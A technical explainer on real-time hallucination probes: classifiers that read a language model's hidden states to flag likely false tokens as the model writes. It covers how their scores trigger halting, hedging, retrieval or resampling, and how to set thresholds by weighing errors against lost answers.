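# Using hallucination probes to stop, correct or look things up while a language model writes

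## What a hallucination probe is and what its score can set off

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations while the model writes, and scores each piece of the text for the risk that it is part of a false statement. A hallucination is a fluent, confident falsehood. In a typical example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), three popular models answered a question about the title of one researcher's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

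Researchers have many ways to find such errors in a finished answer. A probe scores text almost as soon as the model writes it, so software can stop the answer, change it, look something up or try again while the model is still writing.

### From hidden state to score

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The same procedure produces both well-known facts and wild guesses, and both stay in the text and affect everything after them.

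The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to the vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on that position alone. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call this running sum the "residual stream". Its value for a given token at a given layer is that token's hidden state. After the last layer, a single matrix and a normalising function turn the hidden state into the next-token probabilities. The case for probes is that the hidden state may contain a good deal of information that these probabilities don't show.

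A linear probe turns a hidden state into a score like this:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the total, w · h + b, into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −3 gives 0.05. Training chooses w and b from labelled examples without changing the language model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) read the hidden state 95% of the way through the model's layers. They also built a version with small trainable adapters in the layers below the probe. This version catches more errors but can alter what the model writes.

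A linear probe can only recover what the hidden state already encodes in linear form, whereas a larger network might compute the answer itself, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out. Linear probes also need little computation. In *Grounding Probes*, the dot product takes under half a millisecond. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025), probes matched the performance of methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that using a probe as the classifier instead of a second language model reduces computation by a factor of more than 10,000.

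### Labels and metrics

The probe needs training examples with the false tokens marked, and human fact-checkers are too slow to supply them in bulk. Obeso and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search. It picked out the entities in long answers (people, organisations, places, dates, citations) and marked each one as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated and gave each token the label of its entity.

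They chose entities because an entity has clear boundaries and a detector can judge it as soon as it appears, while a claim may not be complete until the sentence ends. But many false statements connect two real entities in the wrong way, so they contain no invented name or date to mark.

The labels are also sometimes wrong. A human annotator agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had not changed. These mistakes affect the probe's training, and they also make its measured performance uncertain because the test data use the same kind of label.

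That check uses the two basic metrics, both measured over spans. A span is a run of tokens judged as one unit, such as a name or a date. Recall is the share of false spans that the detector catches, here 80.6%. The false positive rate is the share of true spans that it flags, and each such flag is a false alarm.

Suppose an answer contains 50 names and dates, 10 of them false. A detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, roughly what the best probes of Obeso and colleagues achieve on long answers, would catch seven errors, miss three and raise four false alarms. If only two of the 50 were false, the same detector would catch one or two errors and raise about five false alarms, so most of its interventions would be on correct text. The share of false alarms therefore rises as the underlying model becomes more accurate.

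Both numbers move with the threshold, the score at which the system decides to act. AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The medical review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it as the probability that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one. For a probe, it is the probability that a random false span scores above a random true one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but a working system runs at one threshold, and two probes with the same AUC can behave quite differently there.

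### The loop and its four actions

Systems that act on probe scores share one loop:

1. Generate the next token.
2. Score it from its hidden state.
3. Compare the score with the threshold.
4. If the score is too high, act.
5. Continue from the text as it now stands.

The rule that turns scores into a decision to intervene is the trigger. It can look at single tokens or at whole spans.

A token gets its hidden state only when the model processes it to compute the next token. The probe therefore can't score a wrong date until after the model has written it. A system that streams text to a reader has to either hold back the last few tokens or retract words the reader has already seen.

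Serving software can add more delay. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library in which a probe signals the model to continue, flag or abort. An abort takes effect before the next token if the model handles one sequence at a time. With vLLM, a popular engine that processes many users' requests together, at least one extra token is released first, and a few may be under heavy load. When a probe is late, the operator has to either let the text through, which suits quality monitoring, or cut it off, which suits cases where unchecked text is worse than a truncated answer. On vLLM, waiting for one slow probe delays every request in the batch.

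Aborting is only one possible response to a high score. Suppose a model writes, "Elsa Varga, the Hungarian bridge engineer, was born in Szeged in 1902." Varga is fictional, but assume she was born in 1911 and the rest of the sentence is correct. The probe gives low scores up to the year, then 0.83 on the year's last digits, which is above the threshold of 0.6.

**Halt and abstain.** The system stops and returns "I don't know." This keeps the wrong year from the reader, along with the details about Szeged and the bridges. Losing those details doesn't matter if the question was only when Varga was born, but a reader who asked for her biography gets none of it because of one wrong date. Obeso and colleagues tested this action on short factual questions. The system answered fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers were correct.

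**Hedge or correct.** The system keeps the sentence but changes the doubtful part, for example to "probably in the early 1900s" or "in 1911, not 1902". In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a high score opens a separate context where the model chooses to maintain, retract or correct the flagged entity. The model can retract a year by saying it may be wrong, but it can only reliably correct the year if it knows the right one. Otherwise it replaces one guess with another. An inline intervention puts the fix into the running text, and the model continues from there.

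**Retrieve.** The system pauses, searches for Varga's birth date, adds the documents it finds to the prompt, and has the model write the sentence again. Dynamic retrieval means searching at moments chosen during generation, rather than once at the start as a standard retrieval system does. It can supply a year the model never learned, if the document collection contains it and the search finds it. Searching adds delay, and irrelevant documents can make the answer worse.

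To **resample**, the system deletes "1902" and draws several new continuations after the word "in". If they come out as 1902, 1911, 1908 and 1911 again, the system keeps the one with the lowest probe score. This needs no outside source, but it works only if the right year is among the samples and gets the lowest score. Otherwise the system ends up with another wrong year that has a lower score.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the action. If 1902 had been correct, halting would have thrown away a good answer, hedging would have added a needless "probably", and retrieval would have run an unnecessary search. Resampling might have replaced a true date with a false one. So it makes little sense to pick a threshold before picking the action.

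### Why act before the answer is finished

The alternative is to check the answer after the model finishes. The main argument against waiting is that early errors lead to more errors. After giving Varga's birth year incorrectly as 1902, the model may go on to say that Varga graduated in 1924 and was 37 when war broke out in 1939. Both statements fit the wrong birth year but are false, so a later check has three errors to correct.

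Zhang, Press and colleagues named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. The models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" in the first token, and when that answer was wrong, they went on to justify it with false claims. GPT-4, for instance, said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. Yet in a fresh session, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false supporting claims as false, and ChatGPT identified 67%. Those models are now old, and the researchers chose questions likely to cause errors.

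More recently, Chakrabarti (2026) found in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that, in ordinary long answers, a false claim raised the risk of a false next claim by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model of one family and 1.71 in a model with 8 billion parameters. The effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed true and false claims, which suggests that it isn't simply due to hard topics producing errors in clusters. Further evidence that one false claim leads to another is that using a stronger model to adjust the token probabilities just after a false claim prevented 21–60% of the fabrications that would have come next.

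Still, an early error doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted mistakes in the history. More planted mistakes lowered later accuracy, but they had little effect on "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar test with written reasoning. After a planted error, 27.8% of continuations carried it through to a wrong answer, 26.9% corrected it, and 45.3% reached the right answer without any visible correction.

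However, detecting the error may not be enough to undo its effect. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models kept doing badly on a number puzzle after correctly judging the draft in front of them to be wrong, though others partly recovered. That is a reason to remove a bad span from the text rather than leave it there with a warning. Prasad and colleagues' results fit this. Their full system cut hallucinations by 58%, and 35 of those 58 points came from putting the fixes into the running text, compared with 13 from the fixes themselves. Some of that gain may come from caution, since the answers with inline fixes also made about 7% fewer checkable claims.

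Acting early also saves computation. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowing When to Quit* that wrong chains of reasoning tend to run longer than right ones, so stopping a hopeless one can save a lot of tokens. Deciding from the prompt alone would save even more, but the decision would be based on much less information.

Acting early means deciding without the evidence in the rest of the answer. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) tested detectors that read text, with and without samples of the sentences that might come next. With Llama 3.1 as the detector, the extra sentences raised average AUC from 0.657 to 0.708 for a method that looks for contradictions, and from 0.735 to 0.748 for a stronger method that compares samples. They help partly because false sentences tend to be followed by more false sentences. This tendency is a reason to act early,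 but it also makes later detection more reliable.

An answer can recover, too. Davidov and colleagues call the benefit of leaving room for this the "option value of waiting". In the planted-error test, about 72% of the continuations ended in the right answer, and a rule that halted at the first mistake would have lost all of them. (The researchers had chosen questions the model could already solve, so the share would be lower on harder ones.)

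### The signal that needs no training

A probe has a cheap rival in the next-token probabilities themselves. If the model gave "1902" a probability of only 0.2, with the rest spread over other years, that is a warning in itself. Entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy sum runs over every possible next token. Four equally likely years give an entropy of 2 bits, while one year with probability 0.97 and three others with 0.01 each give about 0.24 bits. A token-probability trigger fires when probability is low or entropy is high. It needs no labels, training or access to hidden states. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) describes very low token confidence as the typical trigger in recent dynamic retrieval.

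Its weakness is that uncertainty about the next token differs from falsehood. The distribution may be wide because "was born", "grew up" and "came from" would all work equally well, or narrow around a wrong year. Chakrabarti also found that entropy jumps at the start of a fabrication and falls by half within a single token, so the false statements built on Varga's birth year could show little uncertainty.

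The benefit of adding a probe is less clear than the argument from hidden states suggests. Obeso and colleagues found that probes did much better than entropy on long answers. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) set a harder test by adding hidden states to a trained baseline that already combined token scores, the text itself and agreement between repeated samples. AUC rose by about 0.004 when the task was to recall cybersecurity identifiers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. However, the identifier baseline was already close to perfect, so it had little room to improve. A detector that needs several sampled answers to judge one also can't provide a score as the model writes without extra computation.

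## Turning token scores into a trigger

An answer of 700 tokens comes with 700 probe scores. The trigger has to reduce these to a few decisions, such as to flag one date and one name as probably wrong and leave the rest alone. The method it uses greatly affects how often the system interrupts correct text.

### What to score

The simplest trigger fires when any single token scores above the threshold. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines flagged text as the tokens whose scores exceed a cutoff. In Obeso and colleagues' abstention test, one high-scoring token anywhere in an answer was enough to stop the answer. The rule works on any text because it doesn't require finding where a name or claim begins. But it can also fire on a comma, and a long answer contains hundreds of tokens that could trigger it.

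For long answers, Obeso and colleagues instead score each entity as a whole, using the highest score among its tokens. This rule is called span-max. Suppose the probe gives the tokens "in", "19" and "02" in Varga's birth date scores of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.83. The maximum, 0.83, is above the threshold of 0.6, but the average is only 0.39, so averaging would miss the error. The maximum works well for facts because the mistake is often in one token, such as the last digits of a year.

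The training follows the same logic. If the loss treated every token of a false date as an error, it would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless "in". So the researchers combine two terms:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss

The token loss compares each token's score with its label, and the span loss compares only the highest score in each span with the span's label. The span loss is therefore low for a false span if at least one token scores high, and for a true span only if every token scores low. The span loss's weight, ω, rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns from every token at first and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each span.

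Taking the maximum gives longer spans more chances to cross the threshold. If each token of a true span had an independent 2% chance of a high score, a 5-token span would raise a false alarm 10% of the time and a 13-token span 23% of the time. In the data of Obeso and colleagues, the median span has 5 tokens and about a tenth have 13 or more. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a nonlinear probe and a softer way of combining the scores in a span.

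Another option is to add up evidence over time. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, borrows a method from factory quality control called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

Here x is the new token's evidence of error and k is an allowance that makes S drift back towards zero on true text. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold, so several mildly suspicious tokens in a row can set it off even if none would alone.

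Itkin tested this on answers in which human annotators had marked the false passages. The detectors used the text, token probabilities and checks of whether the text followed from its sources, but not hidden states. With thresholds set to allow one false alarm per 100 true tokens, a linear classifier took 30.8 tokens on average to react to the errors it caught. A nonlinear classifier took 17.9, and adding the running sum cut that to 13.4. Most of the gain came from better scores, so a builder with limited time should probably improve the probe before refining the rule.

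A rule based on spans has to find the spans first. In the tests of Obeso and colleagues, the labelling model had already marked them, but those labels aren't available while a model is writing. Prasad and colleagues solve this with two probes. A localization probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, which divides the text into spans. A classification probe then uses the hidden states across a whole span to give it one score. The system scans from left to right and acts on the first span that scores at least 0.7.

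The drawback is that the system may misjudge whether a span is true because it got the span's boundaries wrong. The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 on spans marked by a stronger model. When the full system had to find the spans itself, it caught 56–61% of false entities, and 85–88% of its flags were correct.

### How long to hold the text back

Because each score arrives one step after its token, a streaming system needs a buffer of at least one token. It needs a longer buffer if the reader should never see any part of a flagged date, because it has to hold the whole date until the probe has scored the date's last token. The two-probe system also needs the next token to detect that the span has ended. For a 13-token span, it would hold back about 14 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, this is a short delay of less than a third of a second.

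The bigger problem is errors that the trigger catches late or misses. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports that its risk score crossed a threshold of 0.70 about 1.2 tokens after a factual error began. Stopping there avoided an average of 18.4 further tokens on false answers. The detector found 68.4% of the tokens in false entities, and 71.8% of the tokens it flagged were false.

Itkin's results are less encouraging. The fastest detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm, about the length of an average false passage, so it typically came as the passage was ending. They also caught fewer than a third of the errors. When Itkin counted each missed error as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay rose to 56–66 tokens. These detectors had no access to hidden states, so probes that read them may well do better. Still, a longer buffer only helps with errors that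 the trigger eventually catches.

The token that gives the best signal may come early or late in a false span. Itkin cites work by Snel and colleagues in which the first token of a false passage was much easier to detect (AUC near 0.8) than later ones (near 0.5). In a wrong birth year, however, the error may not appear until the last digits. Waiting for the end of the span and taking the maximum token score covers both cases.

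A system can avoid the wait by scoring an answer before the model generates it, which requires no buffer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that do this from probes that score an answer after the model has processed it. But a score computed beforehand can only reflect how risky the question is, so it can't identify the one wrong date in a biography.

Some failures give advance warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, trained probes to predict when a model was about to get stuck repeating itself. On two of three models, the first alarm usually came before the repetition began, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. On the third, the median alarm came after the repetition had begun. All of these probes had AUCs above 0.99 for telling bad responses from good ones, so a high AUC doesn't show that a probe reacts in time.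 Anyone choosing a probe for streaming should measure its delay at the threshold they plan to use. The researchers leave open whether false names and dates give similar warnings.

### What to ignore

A filter removes some tokens before the trigger applies its threshold. Some retrieval systems skip words such as "the" and "of", which rarely carry a factual error. There is some evidence for filtering tokens with probes too. According to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), information about truth is concentrated at the tokens that state the answer. The paper's method reads the hidden state at the end of the first sentence, where models often give their answer, and this works better than reading the last token of the whole output.

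A trained probe already contains part of this filter. Obeso and colleagues label every token outside a marked entity as true, which trains the probe to give ordinary words low scores. But they weight tokens inside entities ten times as heavily in the training loss, so the penalty is small when the probe flags a real error that the labelling model missed.

A fixed list of words to skip needs care, because function words such as "not", "never" and "before" can make a true sentence false. One of the longer spans in Obeso and colleagues' data is a claim that the US Senate never ratified something because a particular senator opposed it. The senator is real, so a filter that only lets names through could miss the problem.

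Repeated content needs a different filter, because a correct but unusual surname that wrongly scores high once may do so at every mention, triggering an intervention each time. The system can avoid this by keeping a list of the names it has already handled.

The trigger also has to avoid reacting to the system's own repairs. Prasad and colleagues don't scan the text that the system inserts, and they allow at most 30 interventions per answer. Even so, in an earlier version the probe sometimes fired again immediately after an intervention, setting off repeated interventions until the answer became incoherent. They fixed this by adding line breaks after each insertion.

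A popular way to cut false alarms is to require several flagged tokens in a row before triggering, but this suits repetition better than factual errors. De Negri and colleagues examined runs of 16 and 64 tokens. Repetition in their data continues until the response hits its length limit, so requiring a long run makes sense there. The median factual span is 5 tokens, so a 16-token rule would miss nearly every wrong date.

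### What current probes catch

To compare probes fairly, researchers often fix the false positive rate and report recall. They set the threshold so that 10% of true spans score above it, then measure the share of false spans that do. Obeso and colleagues report these figures for two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and for probes with and without adapters.

| Recall at a 10% false positive rate | 8B, linear | 8B, adapters | 70B, linear | 70B, adapters |
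|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| LongFact++ (more varied long answers) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| MATH (worked mathematics) | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

On long answers, even the probes with adapters miss 22–32% of the false entities while flagging 10% of the true ones. Detection is much easier on short answers. The HealthBench results are encouraging because the probes weren't trained on medical dialogues. However, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUC on long text than probes trained on long answers, so a builder still needs to do the expensive work of labelling long answers.

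There are two reasons to expect worse results in use. First, these tests evaluate the probe only on marked entities, so they don't count a high score on a word between two entities as a false alarm. A live trigger that watches every token would still fire on that word. Second, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that hidden-state probes score lower when locating individual false tokens than when judging whole responses.

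The false positive rate may also change on new kinds of text. De Negri and colleagues set their thresholds on one set of responses, aiming for alarms on 5% of the healthy ones. On new responses to similar prompts, the rate was between 4.5% and 5.6%. On programming and medical prompts from sources the probes hadn't been trained on, it fell below 1%, but on two of the models the simpler probes also gave early warnings much less often. An operator should check the rate on the system's own traffic, since a threshold chosen for a 10% rate may produce a quite different one there.

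### Why one flag shouldn't stop a long answer

In an answer with 60 entities, 12 of them false, a trigger with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate should catch 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 of the false entities and wrongly flag 0.1 × 48 = 4.8 of the true ones.

Now suppose the system halts the whole answer at the first flag. That may seem fine for this answer, which has 12 errors. But consider another answer that contains only the 48 true entities. If false alarms are independent, the chance that it gets through without one is

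0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.006

So the system would halt 99.4% of perfect answers of this length. Even with only 14 true entities, it would halt 77% of them.

To halt no more than 5% of answers whose 48 entities are all correct, the false positive rate per entity would have to be about 0.1%, a hundredth of the rate in the table. Recall at that setting would be well below 70%. The same problem arises when false positives are counted per token. Itkin calculates that limiting false alarms to 1% of answers requires a false positive rate of about one in 10,000 tokens, even though the answers in that test average only 120 tokens. In experiments by De Negri and colleagues, where responses could be much longer, random flags had to be about equally rare to stay within a 5% limit.

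The number of entities found in an answer depends partly on how they are counted. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses labelled LongFact++ answers of roughly 700 tokens, with a median of 13 or 14 marked spans per answer. Prasad and colleagues, who told their labelling model to mark too much rather than too little, found about 64 per answer with a different model. The count that matters here is how many entities the live trigger scores, which can differ from both figures.

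The expected number of false alarms is 4.8 whether or not they are independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The estimate that 0.6% of perfect answers get through assumes independence. At the other extreme, if the trigger flagged either every true entity in an answer or none of them, 90% of perfect answers would get through.

Real false alarms probably fall somewhere in between. On true text, the scores Itkin's recurrent detector gave to neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94, which took around 22 tokens to fade. That detector carries information from token to token, which smooths its scores, so a linear probe may behave differently. But there are other reasons to expect clusters. A name that triggers one false alarm may trigger another, and some topics are likely to get high scores throughout.

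Suppose half of all answers are on easy topics with a 2% false positive rate, and half are on obscure topics with an 18% rate. The average is still 10%, but 38% of the perfect answers on easy topics get through and almost none of those on obscure topics do. Overall, 19% get through, which is far better than 0.6%, but the system still throws away about four out of five perfect answers.

The risk of a false alarm may rise as an answer gets longer. De Negri and colleagues found that their probes flagged a larger share of tokens the longer a healthy response ran, though this may be specific to repetition, which tends to start late.

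Prasad and colleagues used a much stricter threshold in their live tests. Before any further training, their model's answers averaged about 63.5 entities, of which 17.5 were false. The trigger caught 10.9 of the false entities and wrongly flagged 1.2 of the 46 true ones, a false positive rate of about 2.6%. If errors were independent, an answer with 46 entities, all true, would pass without a flag about 30% of the time. Even this trigger would therefore stop most such answers if one flag were enough.

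A system that has to judge the whole answer could count flags instead. With 60 entities and independent errors, a rule that halts at ten flags would stop about 7% of perfect answers and over 90% of answers with 12 errors. But with the same mix of easy and obscure topics, it would stop about a third of perfect answers. It also can't act until the tenth flag, by which time the reader may have seen most of the errors.

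Acting on single spans avoids much of this. In the original example, the system would intervene about 13 times, 8.4 times on real errors and 4.8 times on true entities. It would leave the other 43.2 true entities alone. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistaken intervention does. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* recommends that anyone using a probe to stop generation track false interruptions, the overhead of restarting or revising, and the quality of what users see.

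### What adapters do to the model

A linear probe doesn't affect the model's output, but adapters do, because they change the hidden states that the model uses to choose its next token.

Obeso and colleagues measured the side effects on Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred the altered model's answers to the original's, so 50% means no difference. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. KL divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities moved from the original model's, and 0 means no change.

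| Version | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty for changing the model | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, weak language-modelling penalty | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, strong KL penalty | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a penalty, the adapters make the model clearly worse. KL regularisation fixes this by adding the KL divergence to the training loss, so that training balances better detection against changes to the output. With equal weight on detection and KL divergence, the win rate and MMLU score return to about their original levels, and AUC falls by only 0.004. Small KL weights aren't enough. The win rate was only 32.5% with a weight of 0.01 and 45.3% with 0.1.

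The adapter recall figures in the earlier table come from the version with the weak language-modelling penalty, which did not improve the win rate. The KL version's AUC suggests that its recall would be similar, but a builder would need to measure it before promising a recall of 0.72.

Some of the changes may be welcome. In a few examples, models with lightly regularised adapters expressed uncertainty where the original model gave a made-up answer. The researchers saw this only with the probe at the last layer, and they describe the evidence as anecdotal. This added caution also makes the trigger harder to evaluate, because a drop in false statements could come from the trigger or from the model becoming more cautious.

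An operator who wants the better detection without changing the model can run the adapters in a separate pass, as De Negri and colleagues do. The original model writes the text, and an adapted copy processes the same tokens to produce the scores. The extra computation depends on how deep the probe sits. A probe at layer 6 of 32 adds fairly little, but one placed 95% of the way through the model needs almost a full second run for every token.

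The second model can be different from the one writing the text. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe built on one model could detect hallucinations in another model's text, usually with an AUC within 0.02–0.04 of its AUC on the first model's text. A small model could therefore be used to check a larger one's text, although detection was harder on text from larger models, perhaps because it includes correct facts that the smaller model hasn't learned.

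## Setting the threshold to balance errors against lost answers

A threshold low enough to stop most false statements also stops some true ones. How many true ones are worth losing depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. This tradeoff is easiest to see with short questions, where the system either answers or says "I don't know".

### Halting on short questions

Obeso and colleagues tested halting on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions collected to be hard for language models. They used a probe with KL-regularised adapters, and a single token above the threshold was enough to make the system abstain. The attempt rate is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. With a threshold of 0.5, five models gave these results:

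| Model | Attempt rate, no trigger | Attempt rate, trigger | Selective accuracy, no trigger | Selective accuracy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 2.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% | 19.1% | 27.9% | 50.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% | 7.6% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% | 11.2% | 5.5% | 11.3% |

The trigger raised selective accuracy by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5, but the models answered only a seventh to a quarter as many questions as they did without it. Out of 100 questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempts 76.1 without the trigger and gets 27.9% of those right, for 21.2 correct answers and 54.9 wrong ones. With the trigger, it attempts 19.1 and gets 9.6 right and 9.5 wrong. The trigger prevents 45.4 wrong answers and loses 11.6 correct ones.

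The probe stops 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Abstaining at random equally often would have stopped 75% of each, so the probe helps. But it does much worse here than on TriviaQA, where the best probe on the same model caught 95% of errors at a 10% false positive rate. The TriviaQA test was easier because it included only questions where five sampled answers were all right or all wrong, which removes borderline cases, and because it scored only the tokens that named the answer, not every token in the response.

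The researchers conclude that reducing hallucinations meaningfully also loses about half of the correct answers, which they call impractical where users expect both accuracy and help. They didn't test a token-probability trigger alongside the probe, so it's unclear how much of the gain token probabilities alone would have achieved. On TriviaQA, entropy had a slightly higher AUC than the linear probe for the 8B Llama model (0.94 against 0.92), but a lower one than the probe with adapters (0.97).

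### How much a wrong answer has to cost

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −c. Over 100 questions, Llama-3.3-70B scores

without the trigger: 21.2 − 54.9c

with the trigger: 9.6 − 9.5c

The second total is higher when 45.4c > 11.6, or when c is above about 0.26. The trigger is therefore worth using if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good, which would be true in most serious uses.

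However, a system could also refuse every question and score 0. The trigger beats that only while 9.6 − 9.5c is positive, which means c below about 1.02. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, this model with this threshold is worse than no system at all. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Correct answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Trigger beats no trigger if c is above | Refusing everything is better if c is above |
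|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the trigger is the best of the three options only when the penalty for a wrong answer falls in a narrow, low range. It prevents 65 wrong answers per 100 questions, but 89% of the remaining answers are wrong. A lower threshold would raise selective accuracy further but leave even fewer answers.

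Abstaining may also do harm, since people stop using a system that keeps saying "I don't know". For Llama-3.3-70B, the trigger adds 57 abstentions per 100 questions. With a penalty of 0.1 for each, the break-even rises from 0.26 to (11.6 + 5.7)/45.4 ≈ 0.38.

People will disagree about c, so it makes sense to report results for several values. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, did something similar for speech recognition systems, which sometimes transcribe confident sentences from silence or music. They added invented words per minute to deleted real words per minute, weighting the deletions by five values from 0.5 to 10 that they fixed before the final test. Their earlier results show why both counts matter. One change to the model cut the share of speechless clips that produced text from 96.2% to 0.2%, but the model then produced no text for 67.7% of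 clips with real speech. With a milder change, it produced text for 24.3% of the speechless clips and no text for only 7.4% of the clips with speech.

### From costs to a threshold

If the score p is the true probability that an answer is false, the best threshold follows directly from the cost. Answering is worth (1 − p) − cp on average, and abstaining is worth 0, so the system should answer when

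p < 1/(1 + c)

With c = 1 the threshold is 0.5. With c = 4 it is 0.2, and with c = 9 it is 0.1.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the same rule in terms of confidence. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. The penalty is 9 when t is 90% and 3 when t is 75% (the paper mistakenly prints 2).

Other actions need a more general version. Let B be the benefit of intervening on a false span and F the harm of intervening on a true one. The system should act when pB > (1 − p)F, or

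p > F/(F + B)

For example, if a needless "probably" does 0.1 points of harm and hedging a false date prevents 0.5, the system should hedge when the probability of an error is above 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. If halting a biography needlessly loses 10 points' worth of true facts and halting it at a real error prevents 2 points of harm, the system should halt only when that probability is above 10/12 ≈ 0.83. An action that has a downside whether or not there is an error, such as a search, needs a higher threshold. If each search has a downside of s, the threshold becomes (F + s)/(F + B), where F is the harm of acting needlessly and B is the harm prevented by acting on a real error.

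### When a score isn't a probability

These formulas work only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the spans scored 0.2 are false, about 60% of those scored 0.6, and so on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee calibration, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving a calibrated probe's scores leaves its AUC unchanged but makes its probabilities too low.

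The SimpleQA results suggest that these probes aren't calibrated for whole answers. Every answer that got past the trigger had a maximum score of 0.5 or less. If that maximum were a calibrated probability of error, at most half of those answers would be wrong. But 51% were wrong for Llama-3.1-8B, 62% for Mistral, 77% for Gemma and 89% for Qwen. Only Llama-3.3-70B stayed below half, at 49.6%. This is partly because the probe's training labels mark false entities, and an answer can be wrong while naming a real person or place. Anyone who set the threshold at 0.5 because they considered a wrong answer as bad as a correct one is good could get far more errors than planned.

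Scores may also be too high. The labelling system wrongly flagged some true entities, so a probe that matched its labels perfectly would overstate the risk. Token probabilities can be miscalibrated too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

The remedy is to collect a few hundred labelled outputs from the actual system, group them by score, and measure the share that are false in each group. If weighing errors against lost answers justifies acting at a 20% risk, the threshold is the score at which the measured share reaches 20%, whatever that score is.

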